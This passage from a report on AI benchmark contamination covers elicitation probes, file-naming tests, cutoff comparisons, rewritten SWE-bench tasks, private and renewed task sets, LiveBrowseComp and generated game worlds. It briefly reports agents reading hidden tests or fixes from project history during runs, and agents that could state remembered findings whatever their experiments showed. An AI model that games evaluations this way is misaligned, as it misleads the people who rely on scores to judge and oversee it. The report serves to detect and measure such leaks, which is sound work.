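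Canary strings protect only the files that contain them. SymPy's developers had no reason to add one to their copy of the kernS fix, and anyone who quotes a task in a blog post can leave the string out. So a model may have seen every solution even if it can't complete the string.

Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a language model gives to each next token. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. The usual summary is perplexity:

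perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. The lowest possible value is 1. An evaluator compares the perplexity of a gold patch with that of similar code the model cannot have seen.

Measuring perplexity can reveal memorized text that a model would rarely reproduce. If a model gives every token of a 50-token patch a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11, but the model would write out the whole patch in only about one of 200 attempts.

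However, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, point out that evaluators lack the access needed to apply such tests to commercial models. Code is also often predictable, so a repair that follows a project's conventions may have low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. It is hard to find unseen code that is equally predictable for comparison.

### OpenAI's elicitation probe

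Evaluators can also ask a model to recite what it knows, which requires only prompt access. In February 2026, OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI chose these three to exclude reasoning models, and acknowledged that they probably differ in capability.

GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply, adapting to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For every strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the tested model. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong cases that the company published,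 one for each model.

GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of the task's title, which said that a Django login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the correct file, class and method, and wrote the new condition, which ends the login attempt if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch. However, the model put the condition too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another field name, so its version would reject valid logins on a site that passes users' email addresses under that other name. An agent that submitted this patch from memory could fail the task.

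Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method affected by one change to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so any agent attempting the task can read them in the repository. The prompt had already explained which behaviour the change removed, so the model might have needed only familiarity with Astropy's old code to give this answer.

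The evidence of contamination is stronger for Gemini 3 Flash because the prompt contained only the task's ID. The model described the bug, which let usernames end with a line break, and correctly changed the two patterns, giving the exact line numbers.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. It didn't publish the number of strong cases, so the probe can't show whether contamination affects a few tasks or most of them.

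The same procedure gave milder results on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But longer patches are harder to reproduce in full, even for a model that has memorized their important parts, and a failed attempt may only mean that GPT-5 didn't find the right prompt.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar test with human judges and mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They revealed each task description piece by piece and asked the model for details it had not yet received. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled concrete parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The first figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it could often do from general knowledge of Django without having seen the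 task.

### Why recall does not measure the gain

The elicitation test measures the share of tasks a model remembers, but not how many of those tasks it would have solved without the memory. Suppose a model can recite the patches for 18% of a benchmark's tasks. Memory can add at most 1.8 points to its score if it would have solved 90% of those tasks anyway, but up to 10.8 points if it would have solved only 40%.

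Recall is also an unreliable sign of what an agent uses during the task. OpenAI's probe repeatedly prompted the models to remember information that an agent may never retrieve while working. An agent may also benefit from a memory too vague to recite, such as the name of one parameter.

The cleanest check would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the benchmark or its solutions. Only the developer could train that second model, and repeating the training of a leading model would be very expensive.

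Anthropic used a check that took fewer resources in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability of memorisation. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If a task was flagged for any of the compared models, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. Anthropic then argued that memorisation did not explain the new model's improvement. This check examines what the agent submitted, but it can miss a remembered idea that the agent expresses in new code. It can also remove tasks that a model solved without help from memory.

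### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues looked for memorisation by withholding the information that a task normally requires. They gave ten models a project's name and a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file in the gold patch. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten on SWE-bench Verified:

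| Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | Correct, all tasks | Correct, no file path or import in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench, sample | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 43% | 42% |
| Projects in C# | 75 | 30% | 18% |

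The results for newer issues are uncertain because the paper gives a range of 50–68% across the ten models in its text but 43–59% in its chart. This report uses the chart's figures.

The researchers infer that models have memorised both particular tasks and the projects in SWE-bench. The chart's figures are stronger evidence that they memorised particular tasks. o3's accuracy is 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on SWE-bench Verified. It is only another four points lower on issues from other popular projects, a difference that could be due to chance.

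Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to recreate them from the bug report and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences Claude 4 Opus produced matched the repaired code, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Another test gave models only the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini on 11.7%. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so it has no baseline for how often a model would guess a short change correctly.

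The results of the file-naming test have several possible explanations besides contamination. The bug report included the file path in 27% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the filter for such cases relied on simple rules, so it may have missed some. OpenAI also selected the tasks partly for clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. A model that has read scikit-learn's code may also know where each class is defined without having seen the bug report or the fix.

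Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with two other collections of issues. BeetleBox covers other popular Python projects, and SWE-rebench collects recent issues. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, in that order:

| Tasks | All files, report only | At least one file, report only | At least one file, with a list of files |
|---|---|---|---|
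| SWE-bench Verified | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% | 84% / 82% |
| BeetleBox | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% | 87% / 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% | 74% / 70% |

They emphasise that the models were up to about six times better at naming all the right files on SWE-bench Verified than on the other sets. But it is harder to name every file when a repair touches several, and the large gap between "all" and "at least one" on the other sets suggests that repairs there often touch several files. When one correct file was enough, the models did only about 1.7 times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox.

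Once the models could see a list of files, they did as well on the issues from January 2025 as on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that much of what they had memorised was the names and locations of files in familiar projects. An agent can list a repository's files with a single command, so memorising them may add less to its score than the file-naming results suggest.

### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

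If memorization raises a model's scores, the model should do better on tasks published before its training cutoff than on equally difficult tasks published later. This comparison measures the difference in performance directly and works on closed models if the developer has disclosed the cutoff date.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, made such a comparison on 30 research tasks. Each one gives an agent a question from a published study of language models, such as how accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The agent has to design and run its own experiments. Its score is an F1 score, which combines the share of its claims that are correct with the share of the study's findings that it recovered. The researchers separated the tasks by difficulty and compared average scores before and after each model's cutoff. The number of tasks is in brackets:

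| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

They found no consistent advantage for older tasks but warn that groups this small can only suggest that there is no strong effect. GPT-5's average falls from about 44 before the cutoff to 30 after it, but nearly all the easy tasks predate the cutoff. If the mix of difficulty is held the same in both periods, the drop shrinks to about 7 points. The rough 95% interval runs from a 20-point drop to a 7-point gain, so the data are consistent with either no contamination or a large effect.

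Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that an agent that remembers a study still has to write working code and draw its conclusions from the results. But the grader scores only the final conclusions, so an agent could state a remembered finding whatever its experiments showed. The researchers inspected trajectories and saw no agents looking up the original papers, but such an inspection would not reveal a finding recalled from training.

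A power calculation shows how many tasks such a comparison needs. Suppose an agent's true success rate is p₁ = 60% on older tasks and p₂ = 50% on newer ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks on each side of the cutoff is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks on each side. Smaller effects require many more:

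| Success rate before and after the cutoff | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% and 57% | about 4,230 |

Most agent benchmarks are too small to detect even a ten-point drop, which takes 770 tasks if the cutoff divides them evenly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, METR's January suite has 228, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89. If the cutoff split Terminal-Bench 2.0 in half, evaluators could reliably detect only drops of about 28 points or more. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, but all of them are older than today's models. Adding 110 new tasks to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified would let evaluators detect a drop of about 15 points.

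Extra runs of the same tasks help little if the agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others, because the uncertainty then comes from which tasks happen to fall in each group. A larger sample also can't correct for newer tasks being harder. Task sets that continually add dated tasks make the comparison easier to repeat, but evaluators still have to match the difficulty of older and newer tasks.

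### Rewritten tasks

Evaluators can rewrite tasks without changing the underlying problems and compare the same model's results on both versions. This paired comparison needs fewer tasks. If 15% of tasks change from solved to failed after the rewriting and 5% change from failed to solved, about 155 tasks are enough to detect the ten-point drop with the same power.

Chen and colleagues built a system that alters SWE-bench repositories while preserving the bug and the software's behaviour. It renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The agent sees only the new names, and the system translates the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. It also rewords the bug report, reorders code within files and rewrites code near the bug. The researchers ran the tests on the altered code to check that the bug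 remained and everything else still worked.

| Model | Original tasks | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most two points. Agents also needed more steps, mostly to search and read the code. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same repair. The Gemini result comes from only 300 tasks, chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage.

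These drops could have a cause other than memory. A name such as "QuerySet" helps a programmer understand the code, and replacing it with "LedgerSuite" may mislead even someone who has never seen Django. To test whether the changes made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the changes.

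That control is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, but a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, a loss that chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, as it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new tasks. The model therefore seems to have relied on familiarity with the older projects.

But being familiar with a project is different from knowing a benchmark's answers. The drop of 6 to 14 points combines the effects of project familiarity, leaked tasks, and less helpful names. It could also leave out part of the leak's effect, since a model may still remember the idea behind a repair when all the names have changed.

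Evaluators get clearer evidence of contamination if they change what a task requires. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, followed an old Terminal-Bench rule that contradicted its new instructions, and it could hardly have inferred that rule from the task. But each such test needs a suitable rule to change and a new grader, and one clear case doesn't show how much contamination raised the overall score.

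### Transcript review

Transcripts are most useful for finding run-time leaks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found an agent that had reached a copy of SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and gold patch. As with BrowseComp, a reviewer can identify the page the agent reached and the answer it affected.

Training contamination is much harder to see in a transcript. GPT-5.2 wrote down what it remembered about "edit_only", but when an agent opens the right file immediately without stating its reason, a reviewer can't tell whether it remembered the repair or worked out where to look from the bug report.

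Transcript review finds individual cases. Evaluators can then measure the effect of run-time leaks by rerunning the test without access to the answers. Cursor did this by deleting the project history and restricting internet access to approved sources of software packages, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by one. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate information, but the comparison shows that the same environment can inflate one model's score far more than another's.

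### What evaluators can establish

The checks differ in whether they can show that a leak occurred, measure its effect or rule it out:

| Check | Can it show contamination? | Can it measure the effect on the score? | Can it rule contamination out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Yes, for copies in the data searched | No | Only for copies and close paraphrases, and only if it covers all the training data |
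| Canary string | Yes, for marked text but not for particular tasks | No | No |
| Likelihood test | It can provide evidence | No | No |
| Elicitation | Yes, if the prompt doesn't reveal the answer | No | No |
| Tasks before and after the cutoff | It can provide evidence | Yes, with large groups of equal difficulty | No, though the newer tasks themselves can't have been in the training data |
| Rewritten tasks | Yes, if the model follows an old requirement | Only together with the value of general familiarity | No |
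| Transcript review | Yes, mainly for run-time leaks | Only with a second run that blocks the leak | No |

Evaluators could better estimate contamination by combining elicitation with rewriting. If renaming lowers scores much more on tasks whose patches a model can recite than on other equally hard tasks from the same projects, general familiarity with those projects is a less likely explanation for the difference. Chen and colleagues tested both recall and rewriting on the same benchmark but did not report this comparison.

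The fifth assumption therefore holds better for run-time leaks than for training contamination. Evaluators have shown that models remember parts of SWE-bench Verified, but they can't say how many points this adds to the models' scores. They also can't certify that a score on a public benchmark is uncontaminated if the model's training data is undisclosed. They can be sure that a model did not train on a particular task only if the task and its solution were created after training ended or kept private until then.

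## Private and continually renewed task sets

The sixth assumption is that benchmark makers can supply private or new tasks faster than models master them, and that the new tasks are as hard and as well checked as the old ones.

### What secrecy and freshness protect

Keeping a task private does little good if its solution is already public in an open-source project, so some benchmark makers write the solutions themselves. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes this approach in DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects and reference solutions that were never merged into them.

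A fresh task from an open-source project has a public solution, but existing models can't have trained on it. This protection ends with the next generation of models. It also doesn't stop an agent with web access from looking up the solution during the test.

Testing a model can expose the tasks in both private and continually renewed sets. To test a closed model on a private task, evaluators have to send the task and parts of the code to the company that runs the model. The company doesn't receive the hidden tests or the reference solution, but it may end up with a trajectory that solves the task. Evaluators have to trust it not to train on that material.

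Repeated submissions also make a private set less reliable. Suppose a team submits 20 variants of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, to a set of 276 tasks and reports the best score. If the results vary independently, that score will be about 5.6 percentage points too high on average. The error is smaller if the variants tend to solve the same tasks.

A team can also study its failures on a public task set. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, describes a request to withdraw a pending score of 570 out of 731 on SWE-bench Pro. The submitter had written seven of the repairs after earlier failures on the same tasks, and 371 results contained traces that matched later versions of the projects or public tests.

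Keeping tasks private or renewing them also can't stop developers from training on similar tasks, or models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues detected no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, though they studied only four private ones.

### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, divided its 1,865 tasks into three parts:

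| Part | Tasks | Source | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Scores |

The held-out tasks mirror the public ones, and Scale AI is keeping them to check later whether developers have overfitted to the public part. The two parts are large enough to detect a true difference of about seven points. However, Scale AI says on its leaderboard page that it will not publish the held-out results on its public leaderboards. The held-out tasks also come from public code, so only the solutions in the commercial part are private.

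The next table compares scores on the public and commercial parts. The 2025 runs had a limit of 50 turns, and the 2026 runs used a newer scaffold. The 2026 commercial scores come from Morph's copy of Scale AI's leaderboard. The last column shows the odds of success on public tasks divided by the odds on commercial ones.

| Model | Year | Public | Commercial | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
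| GPT-5, high reasoning | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 1.9 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 1.2 |

Every model does worse on the commercial part than on the public part. Scale AI presents this on its leaderboard page as evidence that private code measures generalisation more realistically, while Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. The gap alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because leaked public tasks and harder commercial tasks would both produce it.

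Changes in the gap are more informative. If the commercial tasks are harder, old and new models should be affected about equally. If the public tasks have leaked since their release in 2025, the gap should be wider for newer models. Instead, the ratio stayed at 1.9 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and fell from 1.4 to 1.2 between the two Claude Opus models.

The best scores also rose about equally fast on both parts. Within a year, the odds of success grew 4.9-fold on the commercial part and 4.6-fold on the public part. Most of the measured progress therefore carried over to code the models are unlikely to have seen, though some of it probably came from the new scaffold and looser limits on turns and cost. The commercial scores are uncertain by plus or minus five or six points, and the models with the highest public scores, which their developers reported, have no commercial score.

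GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on public tasks and trails it by four on commercial ones. That reversal is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from leaks, or Opus 4.6 may be better at the kinds of software startups write.

Comparing scores on public and commercial tasks requires matching run conditions. Morph's page lists GPT-5 at 14.9% on commercial tasks and 41.8% on public ones, a gap of 27 points. But the lower score matches a run at medium reasoning with a 50-turn limit, while the higher one comes from a run at high reasoning with up to 250 turns. At medium reasoning with the 50-turn limit, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks, so the gap was about eight points.

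Private tasks can still leak their solutions during a run. Morph cites a user's test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the fix in the project history on 21% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. If Scale AI also packaged the private commercial tasks with their project history, agents could read those solutions just as easily.

### New software tasks every month

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of software tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to reported issues in more than 30,000 Python projects. Filters like those of SWE-bench, along with requirements that each pull request resolve a single issue and change no more than 15 files, left about 153,400.

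A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, revising them when something failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the human-written fix, as was done for SWE-bench. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and 294 of those tasks formed the benchmark.

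Badertdinov and colleagues run every model five times in the same scaffold. Their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. The rule is cautious because training ends some time before release.

SWE-bench-Live takes a similar approach and uses an agent to build the environments. It had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that agents did much worse on its tasks than on those in fixed sets, especially when a repair changed several files.

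Lower scores on fresh tasks do not prove that the old scores were inflated. DeepSeek-V3's December 2024 version solved 35.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.9% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible cause, but people had screened only SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, which could also explain the gap. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. This fits tuning to SWE-bench Verified, but the fresh set is too small to rule out an equal gain there.

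Comparing scores from different months has the same problem on a smaller scale. Thirteen models averaged 12.5% on SWE-rebench's January tasks and 13.0% on those from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages imply that the two batches had 117 and 105 tasks, so which tasks happened to fall in each batch could shift a score like GPT-4.1's by about ten points either way. The leaderboard's standard errors, mostly around one point, cover only variation between runs.

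The same pipelines also produce training material. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, and Badertdinov and colleagues recommend their own tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers can train models on thousands of tasks made in the same way as the next test. Some developers check for direct overlap, and Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company's training tasks share no repositories with SWE-bench Pro. But a model can still learn the test's format and typical kinds of bug from tasks in other repositories.

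Automatic collection is fast enough to satisfy the sixth assumption, but it doesn't make the tasks harder. If agents can fix most of this month's ordinary bugs, they will probably fix most of next month's too.

### LiveBrowseComp: searching or confirming

*LiveBrowseComp*, released in May 2026, uses fresh material to evaluate web research. The paper first tests whether agents use search to find answers or to confirm what they already know.

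In the first test, which allowed no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them. The two models' totals with tools were similar, but much more of MiniMax's came from knowledge it already had. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average without tools was 38.9%.

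Next, the researchers gave agents a search tool over a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents did worse than they had without search. The average across six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents abandon correct answers when they can't confirm them.

The instructions may explain part of that drop. Without tools, the prompt told models to make their best guess and commit to it. With search, the usual prompt asked for rigorous research from credible sources. The collection still contained misleading documents, so an agent that abandoned an unsupported guess may have been following its instructions.

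Finally, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The first finding is weak evidence of prior knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about a topic also searches by testing guesses, but this less easily explains why the models often failed to use good evidence.

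To make prior knowledge less useful, the researchers had people write 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. The facts came from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and they filtered out widely reported events. One question asks for the name of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, which is WorkTime. Its clues include a solar eclipse, a World Health Organization report and a Canadian company whose name contains a word for a nest-building bird.

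Other people then checked each question and dropped it if older sources could replace the recent evidence, if a second answer fitted all the clues, or if any of three people solved it within half an hour. To find other possible answers, four models attempted each question eight times, and people checked every answer the models proposed.

Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 14 to 36.

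This comparison has a control for difficulty, unlike the one between the parts of SWE-bench Pro. A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time, so the new questions are unlikely to be harder in general. They could still be harder for agents, because all the agents used one search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly.

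The researchers also argue that the models that relied most on prior knowledge lost the most. Their figures support this only weakly. MiniMax M2.5 answered almost twice as many questions without tools as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less, by 32.4 points against 34.1. Across the six models with both figures, the correlation between the two is about 0.3.

LiveBrowseComp doesn't separate the best models well either. The top four scored between 40.0% and 43.2%, too close to rank reliably with 335 questions. On BrowseComp, the same four were spread over ten points. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the new benchmark is closer to stagnation than to saturation.

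Such questions also take a lot of time to make. If three people each spend half an hour failing to solve each question, checking the 335 accepted questions takes about 500 hours, and the rejected ones add more. The makers would have to repeat this work regularly, because later models can train on the events and on the published questions.

### Linking one version to the next

When a benchmark's tasks change, its makers can compare old and new scores only if some tasks appear in both versions or some models have attempted both. They can then use item response theory to place tasks and models on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

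P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The odds of success are therefore e^(θ − b). If one AI model is more able than another, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

For example, suppose that a benchmark's makers replace half its tasks. They test model A on the old version and the newer model B on the new one:

| | Retired tasks | Shared tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | not tested |
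| Model B | not tested | 70% | 60% |

B is the better model, even though it succeeded on 60% of the new tasks and A succeeded on 70% of the retired ones, because the new tasks are much harder. On the shared tasks, B's odds of success are 70/30, or 2.33, while A's are 1. B's odds on the new tasks are 60/40, or 1.5, so if the same ratio holds there, A's would be 1.5/2.33 = 0.64, a success rate of 39%. This calculation treats the tasks in each column as equally hard, whereas a full analysis estimates the difficulty of each task.

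A link needs many shared tasks. With only 50, chance would leave A's predicted score anywhere between about 22% and 59%.

The shared tasks are also the ones most likely to have leaked by the time B was trained. If B would have solved only 60% of them without a leak, the correct prediction for A on the new tasks is 50%, not 39%. The leak exaggerates both B's progress and the difficulty of the new tasks. Benchmark makers can reduce this risk by keeping the shared tasks private.

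They can also run old models on the new tasks, which those models can't have trained on. SWE-rebench's two batches can be compared this way. Models other than GPT-4.1 had, on average, about 12% higher odds of success on the March and April tasks than on the January ones. If GPT-4.1 had followed the same pattern, its score would have risen from 31.1% to about 33.5%. It scored 26.7%, almost seven points below that prediction, whereas its raw score fell by only 4.4 points. But Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its own predicted score by nearly as large a factor, so GPT-4.1's result is weak evidence of contamination.

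### Faults in hidden and automatic tasks

Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. OpenAI could audit only the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. At the same rate, about 80 commercial tasks and 260 held-out tasks would also be broken. Users do find such faults in public tasks. Morph describes a task whose written requirements specify an empty value where the official test checks for the ID "1", so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

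Outsiders know even less about companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on private benchmarks, to come with a record of audits, hidden requirements and leak checks. Benchmark makers could also give independent auditors confidential access, or publish private tasks after retiring them.

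A different weakness of automatic pipelines is that they can mislabel task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to label task quality using the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified. It correctly judged whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. It correctly judged whether the description was clear 79% of the time, which was no better than the 80% for always choosing the more common label.

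Unclear task descriptions can substantially lower scores. For SWE-bench Pro, people supplemented the descriptions with lists of requirements and the names that the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, though the additions may also have made the work itself easier.

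A pipeline that uses bug reports as written will keep producing tasks with missing requirements. *SWE-rebench V2* filters out underspecified tasks, but any kind of fault the filter misses will recur in every batch. Collecting more tasks makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error these faults cause, and comparing one month with the next won't reveal that error if both months have the same share of faulty tasks.

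## Generated worlds, unfamiliar games and contests between agents

Some benchmark makers try to satisfy the sixth assumption without repeatedly collecting new tasks. A program can generate a new world for every run, designers can invent games unlike anything in a model's training data, and agents can compete with one another. A simulated business can also score agents by the money they earn, with no upper limit. Developers can still teach a model something useful before any of these tests.

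### Worlds built from a seed

A procedural generator builds a game world from fixed rules and random choices, such as where to put a lake. The computer calculates those choices from a starting number called the seed. Reusing a seed reproduces the same world, so evaluators can repeat a test exactly. They can also make a new world with almost no effort by changing the seed.

A new seed makes a remembered map useless, but remembered rules still apply. For example, a model can learn from any seed that trees give wood and that a sword requires wood.

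In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI trained small neural networks on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a seed, and tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on unseen ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Agents that were given new levels throughout training did best on the test levels.

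These networks learned from scratch, so the thresholds don't carry over to language models. Still, reusing a few seeds clearly makes a benchmark easier to memorise. New seeds prevent that, but they can't show whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of other worlds from the same generator, because such a model does well on the new seeds too.

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates questions instead of worlds. An agent plays a game while a program logs every step, including information the agent can't see, such as its coordinates. The program then fills in question templates from the log, so no answer key exists before the agent plays. Questions might cover how many wooden swords the agent had at step 120 or which direction the nearest lake was in. Excluding deliberately unanswerable questions, there are 39 templates for text games and 37 for a visual survival game.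 A run produces about 80 questions.

The researchers acknowledge that this design has a fairness problem because agents that play differently can't receive identical questions. An agent that dies early also has less to remember. They therefore fix the templates and seeds, balance the question types and can restrict questions to the first part of a run. In a second version of the test, every agent answers questions about the same recorded game.

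These controls weaken the protection against leaks. The visual game uses five published seeds, the text games use one, and the recorded games and their questions are public. People wrote the text games, so a model may also have read about their maps. A developer could train an agent to keep a running tally of exactly the quantities covered by the question templates, such as its longest run of upward moves. Li and colleagues reword some questions to discourage memorisation, but the answers still depend on the same facts.

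The best accuracy on EMemBench's text games was 51.9%, and GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on the visual game. These results come from one round of testing, so they don't show how fast scores rise. Part of the score may also reward forgetting, because an agent that finds nothing in its memory will often be right to call a question unanswerable. With the memory tool Mem0, GPT-5.1 got 92.1% on the unanswerable questions in text games but only 8.7% on questions that link several events. Without the tool, it got 46.9% and 35.7%.

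### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* changes both the rules and the map from game to game. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. An easy first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine several rules.

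To check that games were novel, the designers considered two probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, and their rules overlap little with those of the hidden games. A model can therefore learn the format from the public games but not the solutions to the hidden ones.

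Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. An average person might not solve them all.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even. The 486 participants received an attendance fee of $115 to $140. If each attended once, the fees totaled about $56,000 to $68,000, plus small bonuses. Calibrating short games therefore costs much less than timing people on week-long tasks.

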